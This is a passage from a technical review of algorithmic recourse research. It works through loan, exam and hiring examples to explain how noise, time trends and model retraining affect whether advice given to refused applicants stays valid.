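Each $\Delta$ is a small additive intervention on the recorded features, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Each $\Delta$ also changes the downstream features through the causal model. If the applicant's salary might be 1,000 dollars lower than the bank recorded, the set includes a person with a salary of 74,000 and a balance of 24,700. That person would need a raise of 11,000 instead of 10,000.

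Letting an error in one variable change the variables it affects makes sense if the bank wants its advice to suit slightly different people. It makes less sense for a clerical mistake, since typing the wrong salary into a form doesn't change anyone's savings. If the applicant really earns 74,000 but the bank has her balance right, she needs an extra raise of only 400 dollars. Wachter and colleagues therefore had reason to treat mistakes in a file as independent of one another.

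Xuan and colleagues tried this robust method but left it out of their comparison. With a neural network as the decision model, it found valid recommendations for as few as 2 percent of people. With logistic regression, the changes it recommended were up to ten times as large as ROSE's. De Toni and colleagues had more success with their own version, so the 2 percent figure may partly reflect the settings used.

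### Circumstances that change between applications

Plečko and colleagues split each of a person's noise terms into a part that stays the same and a part that is drawn again, rather than carrying the whole term over unchanged.

In their model of the student who retakes an exam, her score is

$$T := X + 2U_1 - U_2 + U_3,$$

where $X$ is 1 if she goes to office hours and 0 if not, and $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are ability, stress and sleep. Each of the three has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who stayed away from office hours scored 0. With the same noise terms, going to office hours would lift her to exactly 1, and she would be certain to pass.

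If only her ability carries over, her first score is weaker evidence about the second. Ability accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance, so her next score has an expected value of 1 and a variance of $6 - 4^2/6 = 10/3$. She has a 50 percent chance of passing, compared with 29 percent if she retook the exam without going to office hours. The office hours help, but much less than the standard calculation implies.

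The loan applicant has a similar problem. She has 2,500 dollars more in the bank than her salary predicts. Suppose two thirds of the variance in this noise term is permanent, as in the exam. On average, she will be only 1,667 dollars above the prediction when she reapplies. A salary of 85,000 gives her about a one in three chance of the loan, and she needs about 91,400 for a 90 percent chance. The same effect helps someone with 2,500 dollars less than predicted. The standard method gives him a target salary of 95,000, at which his chance is about two in three.

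Plečko and colleagues give a condition, post-recourse stability, under which a lender can estimate such chances from ordinary records. It requires that the noise terms of features the action doesn't affect stay the same. For features downstream of the action, the permanent part of the noise stays the same and the temporary part is redrawn from the same distribution as before. They prove that people with a given salary will then have the same distribution of balances after recourse as before it. The bank can therefore learn what balances to expect at a salary of 85,000 from customers who already earn that much.

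The condition fails if following the advice changes other parts of a person's life. In one version of the exam example, students who retake it are more stressed and sleep less. Even if all of them go to office hours, their average score is −1 instead of 1. The part about unaffected features is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's examples, in which a student ignores the advice and still gets a different score. Doing nothing affects no feature, so under this condition her score should not have changed.

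### How a person's rank carries over

Post-recourse stability gives the spread of balances at the new salary but not the applicant's place in it. For that, Plečko and colleagues use her rank among people with the same salary. They model how this rank relates to her later rank with Frank's copula,

$$C_\theta(q, q^*) = -\frac{1}{\theta} \log\left[1 + \frac{(e^{-\theta q} - 1)(e^{-\theta q^*} - 1)}{e^{-\theta} - 1}\right].$$

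This is the probability that a person's first rank is at most $q$ and their second at most $q^*$. The parameter $\theta$ sets how closely the ranks agree, which they report on a more familiar scale as Kendall's $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ everyone keeps the same rank, and at $\tau = 0$ the new rank is independent of the old one. They write that a person's expected rank doesn't change for values in between, but that can't be right, because it has to move towards one half, which is everyone's expected rank at $\tau = 0$, as $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.

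The calculation goes through the affected features, causes before effects:

1. Find the person's present rank among people with the same values for the feature's parents.
2. Draw many new ranks from the copula.
3. Turn each new rank into a feature value, using the parents' values after the action.

The decision model then evaluates every simulated future, and the share it accepts is the chance of success.

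A bank that has seen each customer only once can't estimate $\tau$, so it has to repeat the calculation with several values and see how much the answer varies. Plečko and colleagues did this with records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. For refused applicants with many late payments and high card balances, they simulated an improvement in both. The outcomes spread out more as $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.7. The simulation doesn't show which value of $\tau$ is realistic.

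With data on people before and after they act, a lender can estimate $\tau$ and test whether the copula fits. In simulations based on the same credit records, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, the test worked as intended when the copula was correct. When the researchers made everyone's rank rise after recourse, the test usually detected the misfit.

If the test rejects the copula, the lender can predict a feature's new value directly from its old value and its parents' old and new values. In a linear model where the old and new noise have correlation $\rho$, including the old values reduces the variance of the prediction error from $\sigma^2$ to about $(1 - \rho^2)\sigma^2$, given enough data. This is a 44 percent reduction when $\rho$ is two thirds. In the simulation where everyone's rank rose, this approach came closest to the true outcomes, and the copula did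 worst.

Lenders would have to collect these pairs, which can only come from refused applicants who follow the advice. The method can correct for differences between those who follow it and those who don't if following it depends only on recorded features. But determined people are probably more likely both to follow the advice and to save, and credit files don't record determination. A bank that ignored this would be too optimistic about less determined applicants.

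### Trends and delays

Even if a person's habits stay the same, the economy may change before she reapplies. Suppose rising rents reduce the applicant's savings by another 1,000 dollars a year. If she needs two years to get her 10,000-dollar raise, her balance will be 26,000 dollars instead of 28,000, and she will be 10,000 points short. To qualify by then, she needs a raise of 14,000 dollars.

De Toni and colleagues study this problem with a causal model in which features depend on one another and on their own past. They treat an action as an additive intervention that takes full effect at a chosen time. A degree, for example, counts from graduation, not enrolment. Each period brings new, independent noise, so none of the noise is permanent, although past features still affect later ones.

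Their first result is that nobody can work out an individual's exact future counterfactual unless the noise has no variance, so nobody can know which plan will turn out best for her. This strongly limits what a lender can promise, but a plan can still have a good chance of success without being the best one in hindsight.

They next consider advice based on similar people. If the distribution of features doesn't change over time, the best action today is also the best action later. With a trend, it generally isn't. In their example a single feature follows

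$$X^t = \alpha X^{t-1} - ct + U^t, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

and the person needs it to reach zero. They conclude that the required change can only grow with time, because the trend keeps pushing the feature down. Their formula doesn't quite support this. Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$, noise with a mean of zero and someone who starts at −8. She recovers faster than the trend drags her down, so the change she needs drops from 4.1 to about 1.1 over the first four periods, and only then starts to rise. For a person who was refused after an unusually bad year, waiting may be part of the answer.

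A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem in general. For any margin, De Toni and colleagues prove that some trend and some delay will defeat it. That leaves open whether real trends are strong enough to do so. For linear models they also bound how much the output can change over a delay of $\tau$, which here means time and not the correlation between ranks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|h^{t+\tau}(x^{t+\tau}) - h^t(x^t)\right| \leq k\sqrt{d}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\|\beta^{t+\tau} - \beta^t\| + \mathbb{E}\|x^{t+\tau} - x^t\|\Big).$$

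There are $d$ features, $\beta$ is the list of the model's weights, and no weight or feature is larger than $k$. The published theorem omits the factor $k\sqrt{d}$ from the second term, but a corollary includes it. The bound separates changes in the lender's model from changes in people's features. It is a worst case, so a large value doesn't mean that anyone's decision will change.

The T-SAR algorithm replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. It simulates many states the person might be in at the chosen time, finds the one where the current recommendation does worst, and adjusts the recommendation to do better there. It repeats this until the recommendation leads to acceptance in every simulated state or the search stops improving.

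T-SAR was tested on three datasets with added trends, using structural equations estimated from the data. The table compares the percentage of T-SAR's recommendations that worked with the best result from any method that does not use a forecast.

| Dataset | Periods of delay | Best without forecast | T-SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Adult | 50 | 97 | 96 |
| COMPAS | 10 | 94 | 100 |
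| COMPAS | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Loan | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Loan | 10 | 65 | 89 |
| Loan | 50 | 39 | 72 |

The forecast made the biggest difference on the loan data, where income followed a trend. T-SAR's recommendations included changes to income, while the other methods' did not. But at the longest delay, T-SAR's success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs, so it must have failed badly in some of them. On COMPAS, T-SAR did worse than the other methods because its forecast underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, which wouldn't be available in practice, it did better than they did.

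De Toni and colleagues reject the simpler idea of giving the applicant new advice when she is ready to reapply, because the new steps would take time too. This is true if the new step is a second degree, but much less so if it is a deposit. A bank could also update its advice every few months while she is still working towards the raise.

Delays matter even without a trend. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* connects ordinary structural causal models with models of change over time, and treats the ordinary models as compressed descriptions of where a system settles. Suppose the applicant's balance moves a tenth of the way each month towards the value that the savings equation predicts. After a raise of 10,000, it approaches 28,000 but never reaches it, and a year later she is still more than 4,000 points short of qualifying. With a raise of 11,000, she qualifies after 18 months. The static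 equation correctly predicts where her balance will settle, but she also needs to know when to reapply. The thesis argues for including time in the cost of recourse, and warns that ignoring it can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

### Acceptance without improvement

Recourse can get a loan applicant accepted without making her more likely to repay, which is the outcome the lender's model predicts. In the earlier example, the applicant could borrow from her family and put the money in the bank. If balances predict repayment mainly because careful people save, the borrowed money raises her score without changing her risk of default. The causal model in that example can't show this because it includes only the features, not repayment.

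*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) adds the outcome to the causal graph. Its main example is a company that screens software engineers. A master's degree makes people better engineers, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is a result of being a better engineer. A rejected applicant could use a tool that posts something every day and look busier without learning anything.

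Improvement-focused recourse, which König and others had proposed earlier, looks for the cheapest action $a$ that will probably make the person qualified, and not merely accepted:

$$P\big(Y^{\text{new}} = 1 \mid x^F, do(a)\big) \geq t.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the person is qualified, and $t$ is the required chance of success. If the decision model is accurate, someone who becomes qualified will probably be accepted too.

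Advice about symptoms can also stop working. Suppose a patient in a closed psychiatric unit asks to spend a day outside, and the staff use two numbers, his average safety score $X_C$ and the result $X_E$ of a quick mood test. In König and colleagues' model,

$$Y^* := X_C + U_Y, \qquad X_E := Y^* + U_E,$$

where he is safe if $Y^*$ is at least 0 and each noise term has a variance of 1. The best estimate of $Y^*$ is the average of the two scores, so the model accepts anyone whose scores add up to zero or more. A patient with an average score of −1 and a test result of 0 is refused. He learns to answer the test so that he scores 1, and the model accepts him.

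Patients with an average score of −1 are safe on only about 16 percent of days, whatever they write on the test. Once the hospital retrains the model on patients who followed this advice, the model rejects them again. The test has also become less useful for everyone else.

Acting on a cause is safer but doesn't always prevent this. In another example, half the applicants for a job have a degree, and 55 percent of those graduates are qualified. All the graduates are active on GitHub. Applicants without a degree are active only if they are qualified, so the company refuses only the inactive applicants. When the refused applicants get a degree, only 18 percent of them become qualified, because most lack the independence that the job also needs. The model can't distinguish them from other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among active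 graduates falls to 43 percent. The retrained model then refuses all graduates, including those who never needed advice.

Improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended university to them if it had used their individual records and required, say, at least a 50 percent chance of becoming qualified. The version based on similar people could have recommended it, because it would have estimated their chance at 55 percent.

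König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid after the model is retrained if knowing which action someone took does not help predict the outcome once the new features are known. Given no hidden common causes, this holds when neither the model nor the advice uses symptoms. That is a demanding condition because symptoms are often good predictors. They also show that advice limited to causes stays valid if the relevant noise terms are drawn again before the person reapplies. New noise makes one person's result harder to predict, but it also means that her earlier refusal reveals nothing hidden about her.

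The researchers compared the original models with models retrained on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed advice. On data about college grades, the acceptance rate of people who acted on counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse was nearly 80 percent lower under the retrained models. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates didn't change in any of the six settings. The results show that advice to change symptoms can fail badly, but they don't measure how often it fails, because the researchers deliberately made symptoms easier to change than causes, and a third of the records is a large share for most lenders.

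### Retraining until the model settles

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (July 2026) follows what happens when a lender retrains again and again. The lender predicts an outcome with a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top x$, and each person takes the action that best trades a higher score against its cost. If costs grow with the square of the effort, the action is

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w.$$

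Here $C$ contains the costs, $G_x$ gives the total effect of each action on each feature, and a larger $\kappa$ means that people can change more. The matrix $G_y$ gives the effect of each action on the true outcome. The lender retrains on the changed features and outcomes, people respond to the new weights, and the cycle repeats. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

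A case with one feature shows how this works. Scale the feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, and suppose that the best weight is 1 before anyone reacts. People then raise the feature by $s$ times its weight. If this is pure gaming, so that the outcome stays the same, the next weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + s^2 w^2}.$$

With $s = 1$, the weight settles at about 0.68. With $s = 3$, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, people put in a lot of effort, and the lender responds by lowering the weight. People then put in much less effort, and the lender raises it again. If the action instead improves the outcome by as much as the model predicts, the weight stays at 1.

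The paper proves that full retraining converges if

$$\kappa < \frac{\gamma}{\beta \Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \|G_x\|^2 \|C^{-1}\| + \|G_x\|\,\|C^{-1}\|\,\|G_y\|.$$

$\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe the curvature and smoothness of the lender's loss function. Convergence is harder to guarantee when actions take little effort or have large downstream effects. In the experiments, the condition guaranteed convergence only for $\kappa$ up to about $10^{-8}$, at which people would hardly react. Retraining still settled within a few rounds for every tested value of $\kappa$ on credit card data from Taiwan. On simulated loans, it settled for small values but not for 5, 10 or 15. Adjusting the weights a little at a time was slower but steadier.

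Once people had reacted, the stable models predicted better than a model trained as if nobody would react. Their advantage grew with $\kappa$, and they came close to the best that a long search could find. This is good evidence that a lender should expect people to react. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the approach reduces gaming, because the experiments measure prediction error and the sizes of actions, but not how much of the response is gaming. The formula for the simulated loans also makes the approval score fall as income and savings rise, which looks like a sign error.

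Part of the instability arises because the paper's model has no constant term. The formula for $a^*$ doesn't contain the person's own features, so everyone gets the same recommendation and moves by the same amount. In an ordinary regression with a constant term, such a shift would change the constant but not the weights. Real applicants differ in what they can do and whether they try, so the weights could still change in practice, but this model doesn't show by how much.

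### Whether the lender should keep its word

These papers mostly cover how to give advice that still works after the model is retrained. An applicant might reasonably ask why the lender should be free to change the terms at all. Suppose the bank tells her that another 5,000 dollars in her account will be enough. She spends a year saving it, reapplies, and learns that the bank has a new model and still won't lend. She did what the bank asked, and if a high balance turned out to be a poor predictor of repayment, that was the bank's mistake, which she had no way to discover.

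Improvement-focused advice only partly answers her complaint. It would make the bank less likely to break its promise, but the bank would have to know what causes repayment, which ordinary causal recourse doesn't require. The bank would also have to withhold easy ways to be accepted that don't make repayment more likely, so it would tell some applicants they have no options when, under the present model, they do.

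The bank could instead honour its advice for a fixed period, say two years, by using the old model to judge people who followed it and the new one for everybody else. There should be exceptions, since a hospital shouldn't discharge a patient because he has learned to pass a mood test, and a loan that someone can't repay may leave her worse off than a refusal. But for an ordinary loan the bank can limit its losses, because it knows how many people it has advised and what it told them. It would also have a reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay, since it would lose money on loans that weren't repaid.
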